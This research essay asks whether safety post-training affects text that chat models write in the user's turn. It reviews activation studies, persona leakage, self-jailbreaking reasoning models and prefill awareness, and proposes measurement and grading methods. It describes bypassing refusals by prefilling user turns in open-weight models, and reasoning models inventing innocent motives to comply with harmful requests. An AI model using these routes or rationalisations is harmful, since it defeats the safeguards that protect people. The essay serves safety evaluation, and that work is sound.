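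In their experience, most of what chat models write outside conversations looks very similar to a base model's text. They also saw this inside a conversation, when a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets. Claude Opus 4.5 continued the message as a Python script, apparently because programmers use that notation as a placeholder. If the assistant's preferences affect everything the model writes, the effect must be weak or invisible in most text. It shows up in unusual cases, where the next words could lead to serious harm or to a task the assistant dislikes.

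### Safety judgments during the user's message

The assistant's judgment can also be present in a model's activations before its turn begins. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers studied this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, the tool that Yang and colleagues later used to track refusal. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation *h* at token *t* affects the network's final activations at that token and later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts:

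*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*(ℓ) and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the activation makes more likely, now or later in the text.

In one example, a user says they took a painkiller and the pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, a standard amount, or 8,000, a dangerous overdose. The researchers read the activations at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. For the standard dose, the chat model's list included "safe" and "safely". For the overdose, it included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's list had words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the warnings appeared in the base model only once it began to write the reply.

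The researchers found the same pattern in ten messages about other hazards and in nine that mentioned a bereavement, where the chat model's lists included words of sympathy. Both sets were small and chosen because they were likely to provoke a reaction. The pattern may arise because a chat model rarely has to predict the user's next word, so training can repurpose the activations on the user's text to prepare the reply.

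As in Kwon's experiments, a signal in the activations doesn't guarantee a change in the text. In another J-lens experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then prefilled its reply with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens list just after the prefilled choice, much more than in the base model. Yet the model argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. It backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences.

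### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the assistant persona itself in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and as its usual self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average activations:

*v* = mean(usual assistant) − mean(other roles)

An activation's position along *v* shows how close the model is to its usual character. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the assistant end, and the bard and ghost roles are near the opposite end.

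The axis originates at least partly in pretraining. When the researchers pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant's end, the models more often described themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists. A user who sounds like a patient professional may therefore resemble the assistant even if post-training has not affected the user's text.

When the researchers instructed the models to play harmful characters, pushing the activations towards the assistant's end of the axis greatly reduced harmful answers. The models often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Pushing Qwen 3 away from that end made it more likely to claim a human life story, and it once described itself as an economist born in São Paulo. Emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness also moved the models away from the assistant's end, without the researchers changing the activations.

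Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant persona. But they measured only text in the assistant's turn, so their results don't show where the user's text lies on the axis.

### Three explanations

Marks and colleagues suggest three explanations for the coin flip and the weapons document.

The most far-reaching explanation is that the network has acquired preferences of its own, which match the assistant's. It would then push any text towards outcomes it prefers, whoever was speaking. People who take this view often compare the network to a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing the assistant as a mask.

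Another possibility is that post-training teaches the model to predict events that tend to turn out as the assistant would like. That would explain why the model predicts that the coin lands on the dice problem, even if no character in the text wants that result.

The remaining explanation is persona leakage, in which training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, or in every character. On this account, the network still has no aims of its own. Leakage easily explains the weapons document, since its writer takes on the assistant's traits and won't continue. It explains the coin flip less well, because a harmless user would be unlikely to have offered the harmful task, and an honest one would report whatever the coin showed. The leaked preference would have to influence the user's report of a chance event.

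The two observations may also have different causes. Marks and colleagues mention that post-training could add something like a content filter to a model that otherwise only predicts text. A filter could block a weapons document, but there is no obvious reason it would favor "heads" over "tails" or the reverse.

Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- **Remove the assistant from the scene.** A coin could decide which of two jobs a stranger gives to a contractor. If the model predicts stories that suit the assistant, the bias should weaken when the assistant has no part in the outcome. If the network prefers harmless outcomes in general, it should remain. Nguyen has not yet tested this.
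- **Change the character without retraining.** A system message could tell the assistant to play a villain. A bias that reversed would follow the character currently in play. A bias that stayed the same would point to a preference in the network, or to leakage from the default assistant.
- **Force the bad result.** A tester could write the disliked result into the user's message and let the model continue. A network that was pursuing a goal might have the user flip again or change the rules. A model that merely found one word more likely would have no reason to.

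Some evidence suggests that preferences depend on the character the model plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measures preference signals in Gemma 3 27B's activations. When the model played an evil character, the usual gap in these signals between harmful and harmless content collapsed at the end of the user's turn and reversed at the end of a prefilled assistant turn. This is hard to reconcile with the network having the same preferences for every character.

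There is also evidence that traits can pass in the opposite direction, from other characters to an assistant that resembles them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that after models were trained on stories in which characters behaved in different ways, the assistant took on the behavior of the character most like it. If traits also pass from the assistant to others, the users who already sound like it should be affected most.

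Leakage and favorable stories both seem more likely than a network with its own goals, since the text that chat models write outside conversations usually shows no sign of such goals. But Nguyen's results don't show whether the character's traits have spread or the predictor has become biased. Fine-tuning on bad advice, for example, could have changed either the character or the predictor. Marks and colleagues think their observations provide little evidence for any of these views over the others.

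### Does the theory fit any result?

One reader of the article on the persona selection model objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. If models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, a supporter could have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, so the models had correctly inferred that the programmer was well-meaning but unskilled. The reader wanted the theory to make surprising predictions in advance.

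One of the article's three writers replied that the code in those experiments contained serious flaws nobody had asked for, such as settings that gave everyone full access to a file, and so did not look like ordinary carelessness. The writer also said the relevant measure was how much more often the model behaved maliciously than before the training, not whether it did so most of the time. The writer added that the opposite of the bird-name result would have been hard to explain, and the reader largely accepted this. But the writer admitted that a harmless model would not have been strong evidence against the theory.

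That admission weakens the theory less than it may seem to. If malicious behavior had a 20% chance under the theory and a 1% chance under its rivals, seeing it would favor the theory by 20 to 1, while not seeing it would favor the rivals by only about 1.2 to 1. But proponents have to assign such probabilities before the experiment, and they have not done so for the coin flip. The biased coin fits a model that predicts each speaker with some persona leakage, but a fair coin would have fit the same model without leakage. Leakage will explain little until somebody specifies which traits should leak, into what text and how strongly.

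### Why Claude turned away and Qwen 3 did not

Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a weapons document, but Qwen 3 continued a user's message about building a weapon. Anthropic may have trained its model more heavily, as the essay on Qwen 3 suggests companies with commercial models do. However, post-training also affected the user's turn in Qwen 2.5 32B, which gave the harmless side of the coin a 79% chance. Qwen 3 is newer and can reason before it answers, and the reasoning version of OLMo had no coin-flip bias. The type of post-training could therefore matter more than the amount, although one pair of OLMo models is weak evidence for this.

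The content also differed. Biological weapons can kill far more people than the explosive device in Qwen 3's sample, and the strong resistance that Marks and colleagues describe applies only to certain types of extremely harmful text. A model could avoid the most harmful subjects in any format but avoid less harmful ones only when writing as the assistant.

The formats also called for different text. A numbered list of instructions has to continue with another instruction, but a user's message can continue with a question, and Qwen 3 mostly wrote questions and uncertain guesses. The same tendency to avoid giving usable instructions could have produced both models' results. Claude's behavior is more notable because the weapons document had no role tags, so nothing in the text marked a place where an assistant would normally refuse.

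Finally, Claude's pretraining data may have contained few documents of this kind, by chance or because of filtering. If so, its base model might also have changed the subject, and post-training would explain little of this behavior. Giving that base model the same opening would test this, and giving Qwen 3 the same opening would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

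## Why a disclaimer in the user's voice might appear

In the harmful Qwen 3 sample, the simulated user plans a weapon, claims to be only curious and then asks more questions about it. Safety training may have produced that claim, but at least four other explanations are possible. The explanations predict disclaimers under different conditions, so experiments could distinguish between them, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

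### Ordinary prediction

People who write about violent plans often don't mean them. They may be joking, angry, morbidly curious, or working on a novel, and many say so because they know how the message looks. A model that learned from such text would write disclaimers about as often as people do, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless.

In an invented example, 80% of the people who would write a certain harmful opening are curious or joking, and 30% of those add a disclaimer. The other 20% are sincere, and only 2% of them add one. A model that predicted these authors perfectly would write a disclaimer with probability

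0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.244

So disclaimers would appear in 24.4% of its continuations even without safety training. A tester who saw a disclaimer in about a quarter of a chat model's samples could easily mistake this for a strong effect of safety training.

The disclaimer also changes what the model should predict next. Among people who add one, 0.24 / 0.244, or about 98%, are curious or joking, compared with 80% of all writers. A good predictor would therefore make the rest of the message milder, so the user's loss of interest in the plan after disclaiming it is not evidence of safety training either.

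The expected rate depends heavily on the opening. If only 30% of the people who would write a more detailed plan were curious or joking, and their habits were the same, the rate would be 10.4%. A tester can't learn much by comparing disclaimers after different openings, so a comparison with the base model has to use the same opening.

### Leaked harmlessness

Post-training may instead have given the simulated user some of the assistant's reluctance, an effect called persona leakage. Because the assistant does not endorse violence, a user who shares some of its character might start on a plan and then play it down. The essay suggests this explanation for Qwen 3's disclaimers.

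If leakage is the cause, the chat model should write more disclaimers than its base model, though the difference could be hard to see with some openings. In the invented example, leakage might make sincere users disclaim their plans 20% of the time instead of 2%. This tenfold increase would raise the overall rate only from 24.4% to 28%, because most of the disclaimers come from insincere users.

If only 5% of the people who write an opening are curious or joking, the same leakage would raise the rate of disclaimers from 3.4% to 20.5%. Harmlessness that leaks into the user's turn should therefore be easiest to detect after the most serious openings, where ordinary prediction produces few disclaimers.

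Another test is to change the assistant's character. Nguyen found that the coin-flip bias weakened or reversed in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice. A tester could have those models continue harmful user messages. If the disclaimers come from the assistant's harmlessness, they should become rarer. If they come from ordinary prediction, there is no reason to expect a drop, because the users in the fine-tuning data made harmless requests.

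The wording may also help explain the disclaimer. An assistant usually warns about injuries or the law to protect other people, while a person who claims to be curious is protecting themselves from blame. Qwen 3's disclaimer does both, since it mentions real damage and then claims curiosity.

### A user who expects a refusal

Chatbot users know that chatbots decline dangerous requests, and some offer an innocent reason before they ask. In the Qwen 3 test, the system message had already described the recipient of the user's message as a helpful assistant. A model that has learned how people write to assistants could predict that this user would offer such an excuse. On this explanation, the simulated user has no harmless traits and disclaims the plan only to get help with it.

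In this special case of ordinary prediction, the disclaimer depends on who will read the message as well as who wrote it. A base model could learn this pattern from published conversations with chatbots. Post-training might strengthen it, because a model that has learned what the assistant refuses can better predict which refusals a user has to overcome. Anthropic's J-lens results show that a chat model can assess danger while it processes the user's message.

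*What would it mean if assistants are privileged* raises the related possibility that a model represents a conversation as one scene, as a novelist does, rather than simulating each speaker separately. The user's aggression and the assistant's defensiveness could then share some internal representations, and a refusal that the model predicts for the next turn could influence the user's sentences before the assistant's turn begins.

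A tester could vary how strict the assistant seems by adding an earlier exchange about something else. In one version, the assistant declines to write a rude poem about a neighbor, and in the other it writes the poem. Both versions continue with the same harmful user message. If the user is trying to prevent a refusal, disclaimers should be more common after the assistant has declined, and they should tend to come just before a request for help. If the disclaimers only reflect what kind of person writes such a message, the poem should make little difference. The test is imperfect, though, because a stricter assistant might also increase leakage.

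### Reasoning in the user's turn

Models that reason before answering often invent innocent motives for the people they are talking to. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to open-weight models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it.

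In 20% to 60% of those harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning included at least one sentence that excused the request. In response to a request for a website promoting hate crimes, one model wrote, "Maybe the user is just curious", although the user had given no such motive. Yong and Bach found none of the most common excuses, including the word "curious", in the roughly 1,000 examples used to train that model to reason. The behavior seems to have emerged from learning to reason in general.

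If a model carried this habit into the user's turn, it would have to switch from third person to first. "Maybe the user is just curious" would become "I'm just curious", which is very close to what Qwen 3 wrote.

There is good evidence that Qwen 3 models reason outside the section meant for reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, switched off reasoning in the 4B, 8B and 14B versions and gave them mathematics and science problems. A separate model judged that 92% to 100% of the answers still contained reasoning in the visible text. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3 8B wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times with reasoning off, while the older Qwen2.5 7B never did. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can move the boundary between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes even when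 all the training is in one mode.

These experiments cover only the assistant's turn, where thinking aloud helps solve mathematics problems. Reasoning in a user's message is a bigger departure from normal text. The essay nevertheless reports that this happened often in Qwen 3, and describes it as out of place in a user's query.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, developed a method that a tester could adapt to check this explanation. For Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and MiniCPM4.1 8B, they subtracted the model's average activations while answering directly from its average activations while reasoning, the same kind of subtraction that produced the Assistant Axis. When they added the resulting vector *v* to the activations during direct answers, the models wrote many more reasoning words and solved more problems. They also studied versions of the models that had become better at direct answers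 through further training. When they subtracted the shift towards reasoning that this training had caused, the models lost, on average, 64% of the increase in reasoning words and 55% of the gain in accuracy. Pushing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect.

For a harmful user message, the tester would subtract some multiple α of *v* while the model writes as the user:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

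If the disclaimers are part of the reasoning style, the subtraction should make them rarer, along with "Okay" and "Hmm". If they remain in messages that now sound like an ordinary person's, they have another cause. The tester would have to check that the messages still made sense, since Liu and Honavar found that the subtraction made models repeat themselves more. A simpler check would be to count disclaimers from Qwen 2.5, which has no reasoning mode, so reasoning style couldn't explain any that appeared.

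### Text the model did not write

If a model can detect that it did not write the opening of a harmful message, it might steer the rest back toward what it would have written, possibly by adding a disclaimer.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) studies whether models detect such insertions in the assistant's turn. It distinguishes detecting a prefill from resisting one. A model detects a prefill if, when asked afterwards, it can identify that some of its earlier text was inserted. It resists a prefill if its continuation moves away from the inserted position, whether or not it detects the insertion.

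Harmful prefills are a poor way to measure either ability. A model that refuses to continue a sentence about wanting to take over the world may have recognized the insertion or may only have reacted to the content. The researchers therefore wrote 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, and rephrased each one seven times. For each model, they kept only the questions it always answered the same way. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier turn. The inserted text supported either the option the model preferred or the one it had rejected.

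Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the prefills that opposed its preference, depending on where they were placed, and never flagged its own text by mistake. It resisted 49% of those placed in its reasoning. Across eight models, there was almost no correlation between detecting prefills and resisting them.

The two abilities also depended on different features of the text, detection more on its style and resistance more on the opinion it expressed. In Opus 4.5, having another model rephrase an insertion multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, but had essentially no effect on resistance once the researchers accounted for differences between questions. Having the insertion argue against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, and the odds of detection by only 1.7.

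The researchers then repeated the experiment with 331 statements and choices about topics such as seeking power, deceiving people and acting morally. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its accuracy at telling inserted text from its own fell from 67% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. When the model changed course, it almost never said that somebody else had written the earlier text. In some replies, it treated that text as its own mistake and said it had been overthinking.

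That is the closest parallel in these results to a user who takes back a plan, because the same speaker revises what they have just said. It suggests that harmful content can make a model change course even when the model doesn't recognize that the text was inserted. A disclaimer after a harmful opening is therefore not a sign that the model noticed the prefill.

Qwen 3 is especially unlikely to detect inserted text explicitly. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Qwen 3 family, detected almost none of the ordinary insertions. When the researchers rewrote the inserted text in exaggerated internet baby talk, Gemma flagged 96% of it, but Qwen3-Coder only 4%.

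A model can also react to unfamiliar text without being able to report it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B read answers to 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other chat models. At each token they measured its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible next token *v*. The chat model was less uncertain when it read its own answers than when it read anyone else's. The gap was largest in the assistant's turn, but it also appeared when the researchers put the answers in the user's turn or removed the template. The base model showed no such gap. When five chat models read one another's answers, each was most certain about its own. In a comparison across sizes, the effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

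Part of the cause is surprise. The surprise *S* of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token before reading it. In an experiment that added one token at a time, the entropy *H*′ after the token followed the approximate rule

(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*)/*H* + β

Here *a* is a positive constant, so a token more surprising than expected tends to make the model less certain about what follows. The constant β was strongly negative where the assistant begins its reply and close to zero in ordinary web text. When the researchers directly changed the model's internal representation of surprise, its entropy changed in the same direction.

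A violent plan is an unusual way to begin a message to a helpful assistant, which can explain why the model's continuations vary more, but not why they would contain disclaimers in particular. The unusual opening could leave the model less certain about what comes next, making unlikely continuations more common. These might include a disclaimer, but also a joke, a change of subject or an even more violent plan.

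Llama 3.1 70B could also report prefills when asked, but through a different mechanism. A chat model has often settled on a topic before it answers an open question, such as a request to name a food. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama stored this plan at the tokens of the user's message and compared it with the answer only when giving a verdict. By replacing the stored values just before the verdict, they could make the model deny a real prefill or report one that had not happened. The part of the change that corresponded to surprise had no effect on the verdict.

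Much of this does not carry over to the user's turn. An opening user message follows no earlier request, so the model has had little chance to plan what the user will say. More importantly, text from somebody else is normal in the user's turn, unlike in the assistant's, because nearly every user message in a chat model's training came from a person or another program. Even if the model detects that it did not write the opening, it has no reason to make the user retract it.

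A direct test would use harmful messages that the model has written itself. The tester would cut each message in half, have another model rephrase the first half without changing its meaning, and let the original model continue both versions of that half. If unfamiliar text causes the disclaimers, they should be rarer after the model's own words.

### What the published sample fits

One sample can't show which explanation is right, especially when the author chose it to illustrate a tendency, but it fits some explanations better than others.

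Reasoning style is the best-fitting explanation for the disclaimer. The disclaimer appears between two paragraphs written in that style, and its claim of curiosity matches the excuses that Yong and Bach found in reasoning models.

The disclaimer could also be an attempt to prevent a refusal, which fits almost as well. The user concedes the obvious objection, offers an innocent reason and goes straight back to asking for information. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that habitually looks for acceptable readings of a request could easily write a user who does the same to get an answer.

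The model may be predicting what a user would write, and nobody can rule this out without a base model to compare against. This would explain the disclaimer but not the text around it, because few people think aloud in this way when they write to a chatbot.

The remark about real damage sounds like an assistant's warning, which is some evidence that the assistant's harmlessness leaked into the user's turn. But a user who had absorbed much of the assistant's character should have become less interested in the weapon, and this one keeps asking about it, so any leakage was slight.

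The explanation based on unfamiliar text fits the evidence worst. Qwen 3 completed the tester's sentence smoothly and wrote another paragraph before the disclaimer. By then it had written most of the message itself, so any effect of the tester's words should already have been fading.

### Disclaimers beside harmful content

Researchers who grade the reasoning of AI models generally don't give credit for a disclaimer if harmful content follows. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 56,931 sentences into 16 categories by what each sentence does. The sentences come from the reasoning of four open-weight models that had gone along with harmful requests. A remark that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if the model goes on to help. The paper classes performative safety as harmful, along with "intent rationalization",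 which means attributing an innocent motive to the user to justify helping.

In other papers, too, a disclaimer or hypothetical framing doesn't excuse harmful content. *SafeRBench* (2025) counts content that directly serves a harmful request as harmful even if the model presents it as hypothetical or educational. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), the instructions for rewriting flawed reasoning rule out the "warn + inform" pattern. The judge in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) records both hypothetical framing and the plan to attach a warning as pretexts for answering.

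These rules all apply to what a model thinks or says as the assistant, but the reason for them applies equally to the user's turn. A disclaimer changes what the text implies about its author but not what a reader can do with it. Accurate instructions for a weapon in a user's message would be just as usable if the user first claimed to be curious.

An excuse can even make the text that follows it more dangerous. Yong and Bach examined 102 cases in which a model's reasoning contained an excuse for a harmful request. They measured two signals in the model's activations before and after the excuse: its tendency to comply and the perceived harmfulness of the request. The compliance signal rose by 3.1 points on their scale, and the harmfulness signal fell by 2.9. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving everything before it unchanged. Both signals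 barely moved with the new sentence, so the excuse had caused the shift.

If a disclaimer has the same effect in the user's turn, the model may be more likely to continue the plan after writing one. The assistant that reads the finished message might also be more likely to help. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

A model can write an excuse in its reasoning and still respond safely. Yong and Bach retrained one of their models with safety examples added to its reasoning data, and as few as 50 examples were enough for it to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still came after reasoning that contained an excuse. Because the same kind of sentence can come before a refusal or harmful instructions, a grader has to judge the user's message by what follows the disclaimer.

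## How to measure the effect and what it would mean for safety

An experiment could settle how far safety training reaches by having a base model and the chat model made from it continue the same text in the user's turn, in the assistant's turn and without any chat format. The tester would pair every harmful prefix with a harmless one, making twelve conditions (three roles, two stages of training and two kinds of content). Nobody appears to have published results for all twelve on any model.

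### What each comparison shows

Comparing the two stages shows what post-training changed. For each role, the effect on harmful text is

E(role) = P(base, role) − P(chat, role)

Here P is the share of samples that continue the harmful material. Dividing E(user) by E(assistant) gives the share of the effect that reaches the user's turn. Post-training teaches many things besides safety, so a developer who has a helpful-only version of the model could add that version as a third stage.

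The harmless prefixes show whether the model can still write in each role. For example, a plan to build a weapon might be paired with a plan to build a garden shed that has the same length and sentence structure.

Testing the prefix as plain text would show how much the role tags matter and supply the comparisons missing from Anthropic's observation that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a weapons document. Plain text is also the fairest condition for a base model. In the chat conditions, the tester could put a few harmless sample conversations before the prefix for both versions of the model, so that the base model can learn the format.

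The prefix has to be plausible in every role. The first lines of an explanation would work, since they could come from a user, an assistant or a manual, but a plea for help would not, since it could come only from a user. A short, neutral user message before the assistant's turn would keep the contexts as similar as possible.

### Scoring substance and stance

A grader should score whether the text continues to give harmful information separately from the speaker's attitude toward that information. Together, the two scores sort continuations into five outcomes.

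| Outcome | Harmful substance | Speaker's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Yes | Keeps to the plan |
| Continues with a disclaimer | Yes | Claims not to mean it, or to be only curious |
| Reverses | Stops | Drops the plan and turns to something harmless |
| Changes speaker | Either | Sounds like somebody else, usually the assistant |
| Breaks down | None | No coherent speaker |

A user message that keeps to the plan but only asks questions takes the same stance as the first outcome but lacks its substantive content. The tester should count such messages separately, because Qwen 3's harmful sample consisted mostly of questions.

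A single scale would mix the two scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic graders, uses a typical five-level scale. An answer that gives full instructions without reservations gets a 5, while one that largely complies but adds a disclaimer or calls the matter hypothetical gets a 4. A model that had only learned to add disclaimers would therefore appear less harmful on that scale than before.

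### Keeping the conditions comparable

The tester should use prefixes of several lengths, because long ones leave little room for a difference between the turns. At each length, the prefix should have the same number of tokens in every role.

A chat model may end the user's message with an end-of-turn token after one sentence, while its base model, which has not learned the token, continues for a page. The longer text has more chances to contain both instructions and disclaimers. A fair comparison would score the same number of tokens from each sample, report how many samples ended early, and ignore anything written after the user's turn ended.

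A system prompt that mentions a helpful assistant might by itself lead the model to make an excuse, so the tester should run the experiment with and without such a prompt. The tester should not instruct the model to play a user, because the experiment would then test how the assistant role-plays.

The tester needs to keep reasoning mode the same in every condition, preferably off. Qwen 3 may write out its reasoning even with the mode off, so the tester should also include a model without a reasoning mode.

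The result can rise and then fall as temperature increases. In the follow-up experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3.5 model reacted sensibly to answers to difficult science questions 0.5% of the time at temperature 0, 32.3% at 0.7 and 16.2% at 1. Testers should use several temperatures and report the result for each.

Testers should also count harmful samples, not prefixes that produced at least one harmful sample. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled Llama 2 chat models repeatedly on 100 harmful requests. The average share of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature. Disclaimers pose the same problem. If a model adds a disclaimer to 5% of its messages, a tester who draws 50 samples has a 92% chance of seeing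 at least one.

### How many samples it takes

As a hypothetical example, suppose post-training lowers the rate of harmful continuation from 80% to 30% in the assistant's turn and from 85% to 75% in the user's. The 10-point drop in the user's turn is a fifth of the 50-point drop in the assistant's.

With *n* independent samples in each condition, the standard error of a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is

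√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 20 samples per condition, the standard error for the user's turn is about 12.5 points. The 95% interval then runs from a 15-point rise to a 35-point fall, so the tester couldn't tell whether post-training had affected the user's turn. With 400 samples per condition, the standard error is about 2.8 points, and the interval is a fall of 4.5 to 15.5 points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work on how small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

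Twenty samples might still be enough to show that the assistant's turn changed more than the user's, since the gap between the two falls is 40 points, with a standard error of 18.5. Finding out whether the user's turn changed is much harder.

The 400 samples should come from many prefixes, because continuations of one prefix tend to resemble each other. If the tester took 20 samples from each of 20 prefixes and the outcomes for the same prefix had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error could reach 7.3 points.

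Results on the harmless prefixes could also change the interpretation. If the chat model continued harmless user messages 90% of the time and the base model 95%, a general loss of skill at writing user messages might account for half of the 10-point fall.

### How reliable automatic graders are

Twelve conditions with 400 samples each produce 4,800 texts, so a tester would probably have another model grade most of them. The published evidence on such graders is mixed and concerns the assistant's answers.

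Some graders miss harmful text when it comes with a disclaimer or a fictional frame. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) had eight models sort the same 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B labeled no answers as compliance, yet it agreed with a stronger reference grader on 78% of them because most were plain refusals.

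The small graders had mostly labeled compliant answers as evasion. Their instructions defined evasion as retreating into fiction, role-play or disclaimers without harmful detail, but they seem to have labeled answers by their framing even when the harmful detail was there. The reference grader found 26 compliant answers in the first set that were framed as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labeled none of them compliant, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b labeled all 26 correctly. A small grader could therefore easily conclude that a user has backed away from a plan when the user has only disclaimed it and carried on. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each category, since a total of 180 evasions and no compliance would alert readers to a problem.

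Other graders make the opposite error. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that models prompted to act as graders recognize refusals well but overrate empty agreement, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide with no steps. They might also overrate a user turn that announces a dangerous plan but gives no details.

Estimates of a safety grader's accuracy depend heavily on which answers researchers include. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four specialized safety graders performed close to chance when checked against human labels. One of these, the HarmBench classifier, was right on only 45% of one model's answers to unmodified harmful requests. But people had labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 400 answers that included refusals,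 and its verdicts matched the human labels on 88.3% of them.

JADES, the best of the six graders in Mu's comparison, agreed with people on 92.3% of those answers and on 95.2% of a second set without refusals. It divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the text answers each one. The developers of JADES also created the first set, so that set may have favored it, but JADES did best on both.

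This method suits the user's turn because it could stop a grader from treating a request as if it gave instructions. All six graders take a question and a response, but a prefilled user message has no separate question, so the tester would have to write one, such as how to build the device mentioned in the message. A message that only asked about the device would then score low because it doesn't answer the question.

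Adding more graders may not help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests where its four graders were nearly unanimous but usually wrong.

### How grader errors distort the comparison

If a grader catches a share *t* of harmful texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

*m* = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

where α is the true rate. In one of their examples, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader is 80% accurate on each. It makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, so it reports rates of 60% and 46%.

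An imperfect grader does little damage if *t* and *f* are the same in all conditions. Every measured fall is then the true fall multiplied by *t* − *f*, so the user's turn still shows a fifth of the effect. A grader does more damage if its error rates change with the text. Suppose that in the user's turn it catches 90% of the base model's harmful continuations but only 75% of the chat model's, because those contain more disclaimers, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts from each. The measured rate would fall from about 77% to 58%, nearly twice the true fall. More samples would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

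People therefore need to label a random selection of texts from every condition, including texts the grader considered harmless. The tester can use these labels to estimate *t* and *f* and recover the true rate:

α = (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)

In the example, (0.575 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05) gives the expected 75%. The tester can publish the labels and counts without the dangerous text, as Bin Safi did.

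### What a result would mean in practice

In a chat product, the model writes only the replies, so harmful continuations of the user's turn are not by themselves a vulnerability. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling from a partly written user turn as a "non-standard" form of access, even for auditors. A product that suggested the user's next message would be an exception, and its developer would have to test those suggestions separately.

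Anyone who has an open-weight model controls the roles, so they can bypass a safeguard that works only after the assistant's tag. In the invented example, moving a prefix from the assistant's turn to the user's would raise the rate of harmful output from 30% to 75%. However, a malicious person would gain nothing useful if the user's text contained only questions.

The added risk is probably small for current open-weight models, because most of them already continue harmful prefixes in the assistant's turn. The added risk would matter more for a model trained to recover from such prefixes in the assistant's turn. If the developer tested only that turn, the results could greatly overstate how well the model withstands someone who can edit the transcript.

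### Whether every role should be harmless

The case for harmlessness in every role is that it gives stronger protection. Accurate instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether the model writes them as an assistant, a user or the author of a manual. Developers can't anticipate every format in which people might run an open-weight model, and a safeguard tied to the content would not depend on the format.

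The case against spreading the assistant's traits to every role is that a model has to portray people who are not harmless. Researchers need simulated users who are hostile or distressed, and novelists need convincing villains. Fiction could suffer, as with the imagined gangsters in *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* who keep disavowing violence. Auditors could also lose a useful source of information if the assistant's secrecy spread along with its other traits. Cywiński and colleagues found that text sampled in the user's turn could reveal facts that a model had learned to conceal as the assistant.

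The conflict is smaller if developers train the model to withhold usable details of how to cause harm, whatever role it plays, rather than to make every speaker disapprove of violence. A villain can threaten a city without giving a working recipe, and a simulated user can persist with a violent plan without knowing how to carry it out, so fiction and simulation would lose far less. Some uses would still suffer, such as testing whether an assistant can correct a user who already has accurate dangerous knowledge.

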